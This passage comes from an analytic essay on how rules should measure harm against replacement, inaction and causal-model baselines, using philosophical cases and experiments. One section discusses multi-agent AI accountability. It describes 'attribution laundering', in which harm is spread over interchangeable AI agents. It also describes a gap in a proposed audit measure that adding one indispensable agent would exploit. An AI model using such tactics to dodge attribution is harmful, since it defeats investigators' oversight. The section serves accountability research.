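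MacAskill grants this about George but thinks many people choosing a career are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the job, and young people may not have formed such commitments yet. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may dislike oil companies because the people who work for them usually damage the climate. If working for one and giving away her salary would do more to protect the climate, MacAskill says, integrity requires her to revise her attitude to the job. He points to Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing.

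Engels is a good counterexample to the view that integrity means taking no part in wrongdoing. But integrity concerns a worker's relation to her own values, and the family with the contaminated well has lost the same amount whether or not the contractor acted against his values. A drafter can protect people like George with a right to refuse certain work, and leave integrity out when measuring harm.

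### How likely a replacement really is

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, gave this reasoning less weight in its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It still held that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but objected that nobody usually knows how much smaller. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the worker still adds a large amount of harm.

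One reason for doubt is that the employer may fail to fill the post at the same salary. In the well example, lowering the chance of replacement from 90% to 50% raises the harm from 0 to 4. Another is that the person offered a job is usually the best candidate, and may be much better than the next. This strengthens a doctor's case for taking the job, but in a job that does damage, being good at the work may mean doing more damage. A third is that the person who would otherwise have had the job goes to work somewhere else. The careless bidder who loses the contract may bury waste beside another family's well.

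80,000 Hours also gives moral reasons against ignoring the harm. On most theories that do not judge acts by their consequences alone, shooting someone is wrong even if a hit man is about to shoot him. Harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. The organisation apologised for sometimes presenting too simple a view of replacement in its early days, and for using that view to partly defend taking harmful jobs.

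It suggests asking an employer what they would do if they could not hire you. This is good advice for a job applicant, but an investigator who asks the same question after an accident will get a less reliable answer, because an employer facing a claim has a strong incentive to say that they had many other applicants.

### When everyone has the same excuse

Sometimes the investigator can confirm that other people were ready to act. Suppose that n other careless contractors are willing to bury the waste, and that each would leave the family 12 worse off. If the first contractor refuses, each of the others has an independent 50% chance of stepping in, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

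| Other willing contractors | Chance that at least one steps in | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0 |

Under this comparison, the more people who would damage the well, the less harm the person who damages it counts as doing. If all the contractors would do equal damage and one of them is certain to take the job, whoever takes it counts as doing zero harm. Each contractor is excused because another would have done the same damage, so a family with a poisoned well has nobody to complain about.

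In Immerman's example Rival Gangs, two men in rival mafia organisations each have orders to kill a politician called Paul. The first man kills Paul, knowing that the second, Rivaille, would otherwise do it. He could give the excuse that Paul would have been killed anyway, but Rivaille could have given the same excuse if he had killed Paul first.

Immerman's own account has the same problem, because if the killer had done nothing to Paul, Rivaille would still have killed him. Holding fixed what Rivaille actually did would avoid this result, but Immerman lets Rivaille react. Immerman concedes that it may seem intuitive that the killer harmed Paul, but replies that the closest-world reading does no better. He also compares the killing with a failed rescue, in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. She would have died anyway,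 so the push seems neither to have harmed nor benefited her. Immerman finds it hard to see why the killing should count as a harm if the push does not.

A baseline cannot separate the two cases, because both victims end up as they would have otherwise. The cases differ in what the agent was trying to do. A rule can explicitly forbid deliberate killing without condemning the failed rescuer, and without settling whether either agent did harm in Immerman's sense.

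People act on the excuse that someone else would have done the harm anyway, even when real lives depend on it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn €10 if they agreed to the killing of mice. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took it, and every group's mice died. People took the money more often when they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome.

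If each of the other seven members has a 58.6% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is about 0.2%. By the replacement formula, someone who takes the money therefore causes an expected loss of only about 0.02 of a mouse. In any group where two or more people took it, eight mice died even though no one person's choice changed the outcome.

The participants in the experiment learned afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have gassed. Compared with a world without the experiment, no participant harmed a mouse, and those who refused the money while deciding alone saved one.

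The excuse that someone else would have acted anyway can spread through a market even when the traders disapprove of the trades. In the experiments reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation towards measles vaccines. When any single trader could supply the whole market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining, 83% of participants attempted trades that would earn them almost nothing. The share was 16% when each could trade only one unit, and 32% when each could trade three in a correspondingly larger market. Participants rated the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the difference lay in their willingness to act on their own standards.

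This result makes it harder to rely on social disapproval to keep people from using the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, report experiments consistent with the view that a clear norm against an act can limit how far people excuse it this way. Their findings and those of Ziegler and colleagues may each hold in different settings. Either way, a rule that uses the replacement baseline loses this protection, because people learn from the rule that the excuse is valid.

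### Judging the group as a whole

Immerman's main reply to such cases is that we can ask whether several people's acts were harmful taken together. In his example, Collaborative Murder, two killers have orders to murder a witness. The first gives him a toxin that makes him unconscious, and the second then stabs him to death. The witness would have been awake for the stabbing if he hadn't been given the toxin, and without the stabbing he would have woken in agony and died hours later.

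With some made-up losses, the comparison looks like this:

| What the killers do | The witness's loss |
|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 |
| Toxin, then stabbing (actual) | 100 |
| Stabbing only | 110 |
| Toxin only | 120 |

Without the toxin, the loss would have been 110 instead of 100, so the poisoning caused a harm of 0. Without the stabbing, the loss would have been 120, so the stabbing also caused a harm of 0. If neither killer had acted, the witness would have lived, so together they caused a harm of 100.

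This answers the question about the witness, but it is hard to apply to Rival Gangs. In Collaborative Murder both men did something to the victim. Rivaille did nothing to Paul, so only one killing affected Paul, and without it Rivaille would have killed him. To count this as a harm, we have to remove Rivaille's readiness to kill as well, and say that he and the actual killer together harmed a man Rivaille never touched. The same applies to the contractors, since only one of them buried any waste and the rest only bid for the job.

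Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, raises a more general objection. Suppose two reviewers both recommend rejecting a paper, when one recommendation would have been enough and each would have made it whatever the other did. If they had not *both* recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the author would have been no better off. So the two recommendations together made no difference either. People who say that the reviewers together harmed the author are comparing what happened with a world where *neither* recommended rejection. Petersson thinks this abandons the idea that a harm makes a difference for the worse, which was the reason for comparing worlds.

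A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by writing "if none of them had acted", but she then has to say who "they" are. If X and Y each fire a fatal shot at Z while a blackbird sings, Z would have lived if none of the three had acted, yet nobody wants to count the blackbird as part of the group. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) consider the obvious remedy of counting only the smallest group of events whose absence would have left the victim better off.

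Judging acts in groups becomes awkward when three people shoot someone and any two of the shots would have killed. Each pair of shots counts as harmful, but all three together do not, because a smaller group within the three is enough. Neil Feit fixes this by also counting a group as harmful if it is made up of harmful groups. Carlson and colleagues reply with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured him, but the two together give him heartburn. Each pill therefore harmed him, so by Feit's rule the two together harmed him. Yet without either pill he would still have the headache, so by the matching rule for benefits they also benefited him, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall to the same person.

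An institution can avoid this puzzle by naming the group beforehand, such as everyone who bid for the contract. But finding that a group did harm does not settle what to do about its members. Immerman leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful and, if so, how to divide the harm. Assigning the full 100 to both killers counts the witness's death twice. Dividing it equally gives each of them 50, but with ten killers each would get only 10, so recruiting accomplices would reduce every killer's share. Dividing it by contribution would have to account for the toxin, which made the death less painful but was still part of the plan to kill him.

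Petersson offers a way to hold members responsible without answering these questions. He rejects the principle, described by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it happened. On his view, even if an act alone harmed nobody, it can be wrong because it belongs to a group of acts that together sufficed for a bad outcome, and its agent can share responsibility for that outcome. He still requires the agent to have played some part in causing the outcome.

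That requirement gives the right result in Rival Gangs, because the man who killed Paul caused his death, while Rivaille only stood by, ready to do it. Likewise, the contractor who buried the waste is responsible for the damage to the well, rather than the unsuccessful bidders. But these results depend on who caused the damage, so the comparison with a replacement no longer plays any role.

### The surgeon who should have stayed at home

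The replacement baseline can also imply that someone who does good has done harm. 80,000 Hours describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, and notes that her true effect could be negative if her replacement would have performed better. This comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to apply for the post, but it gives strange results as a measure of harm.

Suppose that 110 patients need an operation to survive. The surgeon saves 100 of them and loses 10. The next candidate for her job would have lost only 6, all among those 10. If the hospital was certain to hire that candidate in her place, comparing her with the replacement gives a harm of 10 − 6 = 4. By this measure she has broken a no-harm rule four times, even though she saved 100 people and made no mistake that a competent surgeon would avoid. The inaction baseline gives a harm of 0, because all 110 patients would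 have died without a surgeon.

She could have obeyed the rule only by turning down the job, and the next candidate could accept it without breaking the rule only if nobody better was available. If the rule applied to every post, only the best available candidate would be allowed to work. The harm attributed to her would also increase each time a more skilful surgeon became available to replace her, even if her own results stayed the same. The replacement might go on to save many people at another hospital, but those rescues would not cancel the four deaths, because harm cannot fall below zero for any patient.

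A small chance that the post would have stayed empty barely reduces the harm attributed to her. If the hospital had a 95% chance of hiring the next candidate, each of those four patients had a 95% chance of surviving without her, so the harm is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If the formula compared total deaths instead, it would give 0, because the expected number of deaths without her is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 110 = 11.2, which is more than the 10 who died. The small chance that the other 100 patients would have died would outweigh the four deaths.

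One repair is to compare the surgeon with a standard replacement instead of the actual next candidate. Baseball statisticians do something similar when they measure how many more wins a player contributes than a replacement-level player would. A surgeon would then do no harm if she served every patient at least as well as a barely qualified surgeon would, whoever else had applied. A standard replacement can also be law-abiding, which avoids the problem with Rivaille, because no law-abiding person would have killed Paul in the killer's place. But somebody has to decide what a standard surgeon or contractor would do, and the baseline then works much like the duty baseline. It also no longer describes what would really have happened, which was the appeal of the replacement comparison.

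### Responsibility and replacement

People seem to think that being replaceable matters. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested how it affects judgments of responsibility. Half of the participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. They saw who had helped to build a ship and how many others in each trade could have stepped in, and rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. The other half judged coloured gears in a machine, where spare gears could replace broken ones.

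Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would hold a helper less responsible the higher the chance that someone could have taken over:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that a particular replacement would have been available. The formula is the same as for the willing contractors, except that the chances can differ.

Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half judging people and half judging gears. The first varied the number of replacements from none to three. Ratings fell as replacements were added, with the largest drop between none and one. The replacement model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears. It also described 32 of the 50 participants who judged people, and 37 of the 50 who judged gears, better than a model that gives every contributor equal credit.

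The second experiment varied how busy the replacement people were, or how brittle the replacement gears were. A craftsperson with four busy replacements received an average responsibility rating of 69.5, against 63.3 for one whose four replacements were readily available, so participants considered more than the number of replacements. The third experiment also varied how available the actual contributor had been. More replaceable contributors again received lower responsibility ratings. Contributors who had been more available received higher ratings, an effect that was clear for gears but not reliable for people.

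These results lend some support to the idea behind the replacement baseline, but not to its quantitative predictions. According to the fitted model, four readily available replacements made it more than 99% likely that someone else would have done the job. If responsibility depended only on the difference a person made, the rating would have been close to 0, but it was 63.3. Many participants gave everyone equal credit regardless of the number of replacements, and one explained that a ship needs all three trades.

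Responsibility also differs from harm. A responsibility rating divides credit for an outcome among the people or parts that produced it, whereas harm depends on how much worse off someone is than in a baseline. The participants could hold a gear responsible for a working machine, but a gear can't break a no-harm rule. Wu and Gerstenberg distinguish this causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which also depends on what a person intended.

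The experiments covered only good outcomes, in which every ship was finished and every machine worked. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame for bad outcomes to follow the same pattern, and cite earlier experiments with mice in support, but they did not test this. If they are right, the ratings support a rule that lets replaceability reduce a penalty somewhat, and are evidence against one that lets it reduce the harm to zero.

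## Whether other people react in the comparison world

If the water-plant operator stays at home and other people can react, her deputy takes the controls, so absence turns into replacement. We could instead hold others fixed, which means keeping their conduct in the comparison world as it actually was. The deputy was at home that night, so he stays there and the control room is empty.

Every baseline leaves open whether other people react in the comparison world. For the first row below, suppose a supervisor would have sent for the deputy if she had found the operator idle.

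| Baseline | If others react | Harm | If others are held fixed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | The supervisor sends for the deputy, 4 ill | 6 | Nobody treats the water, 40 ill | 0 |
| Absence that night | The deputy covers the shift, 4 ill | 6 | Nobody treats the water, 40 ill | 0 |
| Nobody ever filled the post | The town keeps its old supply, 0 ill | 10 | The town has abandoned its old supply, 40 ill | 0 |

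The replacement baseline must also specify whether other people react. Suppose a chemist trusts the operator but would have checked the deputy's dose and corrected it. If the chemist reacts to the change of staff, nobody falls ill in the comparison world, and the harm rises from 6 to 10.

If other people's conduct is held fixed, the operator counts as doing no harm in any row of the table, because the comparison leaves out the help that people around her would have given. The contractor who buried waste near a family's well does count as harming them. The rival bidders never touched the well, so with their conduct held fixed the family loses nothing in the comparison world, and the harm is 10 however many rivals were waiting. Letting others react increases the harm if they would have made things better without the agent, and reduces it if they would have made things worse.

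Holding other people's actions fixed also gives the verdicts Johansson and Risberg found intuitive in their two cases against the inaction baseline. If Bobby ignores Phil and his brother Billy still chokes nobody, Phil is at 80 instead of 40, so Bobby harmed him. If Catwoman ignores Batman's question and he still buys the golf clubs he actually bought, Robin is no better off, so her advice did no harm. The second verdict, however, depends on a comparison world in which Batman follows advice that nobody gave him.

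### A figure that needs only the record

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, accept such impossible worlds because they make the calculation easier. They wanted to reward each of many learning programs for its own contribution to a group's success:

reward = value of what everyone did − value of the same record with this agent's conduct set to zero

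The wonderful life utility is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have become without him. In the film, the town reacts to his absence. The formula changes only the agent's own recorded actions, so nobody has to work out how the others would have behaved.

In one experiment, 168 simulated drinkers each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar that was most enjoyable with 6 people in it. One reward was the value of a drinker's night minus its value with one person fewer. Groups that learned from this reward reached the best possible total. Groups whose members split each night's value equally did worst.

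Wolpert and colleagues guarantee good results only when agents do not affect one another's later behaviour. A drafter can rarely assume this, but their practical point still applies. An investigator usually has some record of what the deputy did that night, but has to guess what he would have done in the comparison world.

### Causal models and blocked paths

A causal model makes the choice explicit. It has a variable for each thing that could have gone differently and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. A small model of the water plant needs three equations: the operator comes to work; the deputy comes if the operator does not; and the number of people who fall ill is 10 if the operator doses, 4 if the deputy does and 40 if nobody does.

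To find out what would have happened without the operator, we replace her equation with "stays at home" and recalculate everything that depends on it. The deputy then comes in, and 4 people fall ill. If we also hold the deputy fixed by replacing his equation with "stays at home", 40 people fall ill.

Richens and colleagues describe this as choosing causal paths. The operator's absence affects the town's health directly, and also along a path that runs through the deputy. Their path-specific harm counts only the paths that the person asking has chosen:

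harm = well-being under the default action, with its effects spreading only along the chosen paths − actual well-being, or 0 if that difference is negative

The actual act is compared with a default action. When an outcome depends on chance, the harm is averaged over the possibilities. The total harm includes the effects along every path from the act to the outcome, while the direct harm includes only those along the path that runs straight between them.

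The reactions that matter may be well meant. In one of their examples, patients in a drug trial who do not get the drug receive extra care. Suppose a patient who took the drug has a health score of 70. She would have scored 75 with the extra care alone, and 50 with neither. If the staff react in the comparison world, the drug's total effect was to harm her by 5. If we block the path from the drug to the extra care, its direct effect was to benefit her by 20. A health service deciding whether to buy the drug wants the direct effect, because its other patients will not get the extra care. A patient who complains about the trial has reason to ask for the total effect.

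### A robbery and a shooting

Richens and colleagues use a pair of cases to argue that neither treatment of other people is always right. In one, two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following Bob, who has $2. Alice notices Eve, who is the better thief, so she moves first and takes $1. Eve would have taken both dollars, but she cannot rob Bob when he has just discovered a theft.

In the other case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and has no clear shot at her, but she can shoot Bob so that he dies painlessly.

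The same equations describe both cases. Bob's outcome scores 2 at best, 1 in the middle and 0 at worst.

| World | Robbery | Shooting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Bob has $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve reacts | Bob has nothing | Eve tortures Bob to death | 0 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve is held fixed | Bob has $2 | Bob lives | 2 |

In each case the total harm is 0 and the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1. Intuitively, though, Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Since the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the robbery and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in response to what Eve was about to do, and leaving out the effect on Eve would miss the purpose of the act. They add that direct harm is still the right measure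 of whether shooting people is harmful in itself.

This makes the measurement depend on Alice's motive. Suppose she robbed Bob of one dollar so that he would keep the other. By the same reasoning she did him no harm, and any thief with a greedier rival could claim to have acted for the victim's sake. A rule can avoid this by using the direct figure in both cases and letting Alice argue in her defence that she acted to spare Bob something worse. The harm then goes on the record, and she has to prove her motive.

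An investigator might also want to know how much of an effect came through other people. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, calculate this for a simulated sepsis patient whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat unsuccessfully. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressor drugs instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

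These shares add up because of the order in which Triantafyllou and colleagues make the changes. They first change everyone's later actions while leaving the original treatment in place, and then change the treatment. Adding the effect of the treatment with later actions held fixed to the effect of the later actions alone can give the wrong total. In the robbery, removing Alice's theft while Eve stands by leaves Bob $1 better off. Adding Eve's attempt while Alice still robs him changes nothing, because Eve cannot succeed. The sum is a gain of $1, but if Alice does nothing and Eve reacts, Bob is $1 worse off. A rule can use both the figure with reactions and the figure with later actions held fixed, but it should not treat them as shares of one total.

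### Harm as actual causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, want a single definition of harm that does not require choosing paths. They start from actual causation, the relation between an event that occurred and an effect it brought about. The simplest test for actual causation is whether the effect would not have occurred without the event. This test fails in cases of preemption. In an example they take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him.

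Halpern's test lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we remove the suspected cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Beckers and colleagues combine this test with a default level of well-being, which whoever builds the model must set and defend. Their definition has three conditions:

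| Condition | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Below the default | The person is worse off than the default level | Separates harming from failing to benefit |
| Actual cause | The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one | Finds harm in cases of preemption |
| No rescue from worse | Under that alternative, with everything free to react, the person would have been at least as well off | Identifies what they call strict harm |

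An act that meets the first two conditions is a harm. If it meets all three for the same alternative, it is a strict harm.

Batman does not harm Robin by keeping his own golf clubs if the default is Robin without clubs, because Robin is no worse off than in that default. The gangster who killed Paul strictly harmed him, since Paul would have been no worse off if Rivaille, the rival killer, had killed him instead. This stops each of several willing killers from denying harm on the grounds that another would have killed the victim anyway.

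If the default is the best outcome in each case, Alice harmed Bob both when she robbed him and when she shot him, but neither act was a strict harm because Eve would have done worse. The definition can separate the two cases only if their defaults differ. If the default for a man in Eve's hands is death by torture, shooting him leaves him better off than the default and so does not harm him. Beckers and colleagues handle disagreements about euthanasia in this way.

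Beckers and colleagues also apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The human driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence, and Bob's injuries are milder than the collision would have caused. They show that steering into the fence harmed Bob by holding fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. With that fact fixed, he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. The harm is not strict, so the manufacturer can say that it was justified. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If an alert is added to the list of alternatives, and assuming Bob is right about his driving, the same manoeuvre counts as a strict harm.

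This example holds fixed that a collision did not happen, so in the comparison world the car drives straight at an obstacle and never reaches it. A no-harm rule should hold fixed only what other people did. The rescuer pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. If we hold fixed that the first car never hit her, she would have lived without the push, and the rescuer strictly harmed her. If we hold fixed only conduct, the first driver still drives on and kills her, so the push did no harm. Paul still survives in the comparison world, because Rivaille did nothing. Holding conduct fixed therefore distinguishes the failed rescue from the gang killing, which look alike when everyone is free to react.

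### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the three-condition definition finds harm where there seems to be none. A soldier is drowning in a river. His officer could swim out to him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot only if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second only if he does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

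The officer could not have saved him, but Halpern's test lets us hold one sharpshooter fixed while the other reacts. This table shows what happens if the officer attempts the rescue. The "rescue" sharpshooter fires if there is a rescue attempt, and the "no rescue" sharpshooter fires if there is none.

| "Rescue" sharpshooter | "No rescue" sharpshooter | Who fires | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Reacts | "Rescue" only | Dies |
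| Held fixed | Held fixed | "No rescue" only | Dies |
| Reacts | Held fixed | Both | Dies |
| Held fixed | Reacts | Neither | Lives |

The last row is enough to make the officer's decision an actual cause of the death. The default has to be above death, because otherwise not even the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would have harmed him. So the officer harmed the soldier. He also strictly harmed him, because the soldier would have been no worse off after a rescue attempt.

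Beckers and colleagues answer with a simpler case of the same kind. Two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot, but one is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders. The victim therefore dies either way. Beckers and colleagues agree that it sounds wrong to say the officer caused the death by withholding the order. They suggest that a theory of causation could treat giving an order differently from not giving one, but set the problem aside because it affects causation generally, not just harm.

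Philosophers can reasonably divide the work this way, but an officer facing a disciplinary hearing needs an answer. A drafter can give him one by allowing only two comparisons, one in which everyone else reacts and one in which everyone else does what they actually did. The soldier dies in both, so the officer did no harm. This restriction also makes the investigation manageable, because with 20 other people involved there are more than a million ways to choose whose actions to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues accept that their definition is intractable for large models, though they expect that a policymaker can usually describe a case with a few variables.

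### What each side leaves to the person asking

The two groups also disagree about how much the person asking should be free to choose. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in an earlier version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, objected that the default action can never be harmful under Richens and colleagues' definition. Suppose a doctor prescribes a medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If prescribing that medicine is the default, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the harm is 0.

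Richens and colleagues reply that any act does no harm compared with itself. They see the default as just a point of comparison that carries no moral approval. Someone who wants to know whether the medicine harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment. In the 2024 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues press the objection further. They argue that if any act can serve as the default, the notion of a default has little purpose and the definition does not answer whether an act caused harm.

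They make a similar complaint about paths. Richens and colleagues can get the same verdict as Halpern's test in cases of preemption by blocking the right path, but they give no general method for finding it, so people can choose a path that gives the result they want. Richens and colleagues answer that medical statisticians also have to decide which treatment to compare with and which effects to include, and that these decisions don't follow from any definition of a treatment effect.

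The answer works for a statistician, who has no stake in the result. In a dispute, the contractor will argue that the comparison world should include his rivals' reactions, and the family will argue that it shouldn't. A rule therefore has to settle both the default action and how to treat other people's reactions before anything goes wrong, much as Chen's insurance contract fixes the safe default for each kind of action. Beckers and colleagues also need to fix the default level and the list of alternatives in advance, because changing either can change their verdict.

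The groups disagree again when someone replaces what the victim lost. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals it, and his colleague Eve gives him $1 out of pity. Richens and colleagues say that Alice harmed Bob by $1, because with Eve's gift held fixed, he would have had $2 without the theft. Under the three-condition definition, Alice did no harm if the default is $1, because Bob still has $1. Beckers and colleagues accept this verdict and think that people who say Alice harmed Bob are confusing harm with blame.

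Most drafters should side with Richens and colleagues and hold other people's actions fixed in the comparison world. If a charity digs a new well for a family whose water a contractor ruined, a rule that lets the charity react counts no loss, because without the damage the charity would not have dug the well and the family would still have had one good well. The contractor then benefits from the charity paying for his damage. If the gift is held fixed, the family would have had two good wells, so the loss of one still counts.

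The difference between harm and blame also matters in a case that Richens and colleagues devised and Beckers and colleagues retell. Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Eve then robs Robin, whom she would not have dared to attack if he had been holding a club. Batman knew nothing of her plan. Richens and colleagues say that he merely failed to benefit Robin. Beckers and colleagues say that he harmed Robin without being to blame, just as a forest fire causes harm without being to blame. This may be an acceptable use of the word "harm", but a rule that forbade harm in this sense would forbid Batman to keep his own clubs. A rule that uses their definition therefore needs a condition about what the agent could foresee or was obliged to do.

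### Replaying what a group of AI agents did

The contractor's rivals happened to be there, but someone who runs a group of AI agents can create rivals on purpose. That person can spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that the harm would have happened even if any one of them had been absent. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this attribution laundering. They propose a system that would record what such agents do and replay it after an accident.

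The record would include each model's version and settings and everything its tools returned. Investigators would then run the events again with one agent, X, removed, and measure two effects:

systemic effect of X = chance of the harm − chance of the harm without X, with the other agents free to react

contingent effect of X = the same difference, with chosen events held as recorded

Suppose three agents each have instructions to delete a company's files unless another agent has already done so. The first agent deletes them. If investigators remove the first agent from the comparison world and let the others react, one of them deletes the files instead, so the systemic effect is 0. If investigators keep the other two inactive, as they were in the actual case, the files survive and the contingent effect is 1.

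Sardianos and colleagues count an agent as a cause if the contingent effect is clearly above a threshold the investigators declared. They also report how many other agents the investigators had to hold inactive, which is two in this example. If a search finds no cause, they report how far it went and do not treat the result as an exoneration.

Holding others fixed helps here because the other two agents only stood by. If two agents had both deleted the files, each deletion being enough, then removing either one while holding the other to its recorded conduct would not save them. Both contingent effects would be 0, just as neither of Petersson's two reviewers made a difference to the rejected paper. To detect this, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing the whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time:

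ρ = (effect of removing everyone − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone) ÷ effect of removing everyone

They call ρ the synergy residual. A value near 1 means that the group did harm that no member could have prevented alone. They read a value of 0 or below as a sign that individual members could have prevented it. Here are three simple groups:

| Group | Effects of removing each agent alone | Effect of removing everyone | ρ |
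|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, any of which would do the harm | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents in a chain, each of them needed | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Two interchangeable writers and one sender | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last group shows a weakness in ρ. Suppose the harm is a fraudulent email that either writer could draft but only the sender can send. The writers are as interchangeable as the agents in the first row, yet ρ is 0 because the sender alone could have stopped the email. Anyone who wanted to hide laundering could therefore add one indispensable agent to the end of the process. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in groups that are partly redundant and partly a chain.

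They would also divide responsibility by the Shapley value, following *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026). This means removing the agents one by one in every possible order and giving each agent the average difference its removal makes. In the email case, the sender gets two thirds and each writer one sixth, so the writers are no longer left out. But adding more interchangeable agents still shrinks every share, just as recruiting accomplices shrank the killers' shares in the previous section.

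Nobody has yet built or tested the HANSARD design, but software exists for the half of the comparison that includes reactions. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that redraws one step of an agent's run, lets the run continue from there, and measures how the outcomes shift. Shah tested it on artificial cases in which the true cause was known.

The largest gap that Sardianos and colleagues identify is how to tell when a replay is a valid guide to what would have happened. If a company rents its AI model from a supplier, the supplier may have changed the model since the accident, so the agents in the replay would differ from those that acted. Sardianos and colleagues say investigators should then make no claim about causes. Their measure of laundering could also raise false alarms, because engineers often run spare copies of an agent to keep a service working when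 one fails.

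## Measuring harm against a baseline when outcomes are uncertain

Even an investigator who knows exactly what happened at the water plant has to compare it with a night that could have gone several ways. The operator's mistake made 10 people ill. If her deputy had been on duty, 4 of those 10 might have fallen ill on a good night, and all 10 plus 5 others on a bad one. If good and bad nights are equally likely, the deputy's average is 9.5 illnesses, and subtracting that from 10 gives a harm of only 0.5. But 6 of the operator's victims had a 50% chance of staying well with the deputy, so the harm to them is 3 expected illnesses.

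Richens and colleagues get the larger figure because they compare outcomes before averaging. For one person:

expected harm = the average, over everything that might happen, of (well-being under the default action − well-being under the actual act, or 0 if that difference is negative)

Expected benefit is the same average with the subtraction reversed. This method is stricter than the replacement formula, which averages before subtracting. For a contractor with a 90% chance of being replaced by a more careless one, the harm is 1 under this method and 0 under the replacement formula, because there is a 10% chance that the family would have lost nothing.

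Richens and colleagues also prove that the two averages are linked:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected well-being under the act − expected well-being under the default action

At the plant, the operator spared 5 people a 50% chance of illness, a benefit of 2.5. Subtracting the harm of 3 from this benefit gives −0.5, the difference between the averages. Because benefits offset harms in an average, two acts can have the same average result while one does far more harm than the other.

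### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

In their model, three independent traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Out of 100 patients:

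| Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robust, not allergic | Live | Live | Live |
| 10 robust, allergic | Live | Live | Die |
| 24 not robust, not resistant, not allergic | Die | Live | Live |
| 6 not robust, not resistant, allergic | Die | Live | Die |
| 16 not robust, resistant, not allergic | Die | Die | Live |
| 4 not robust, resistant, allergic | Die | Die | Die |

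Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30 people and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered without it. Both save a net 30 lives. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

We can use the same model to calculate the harm after a patient dies. If she dies after treatment 2, there is a 50% chance that she was robust and would have lived untreated, so the harm is half a life. If she dies after treatment 1, the harm is 0, because the disease would have killed her anyway.

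Changing the default action changes the results:

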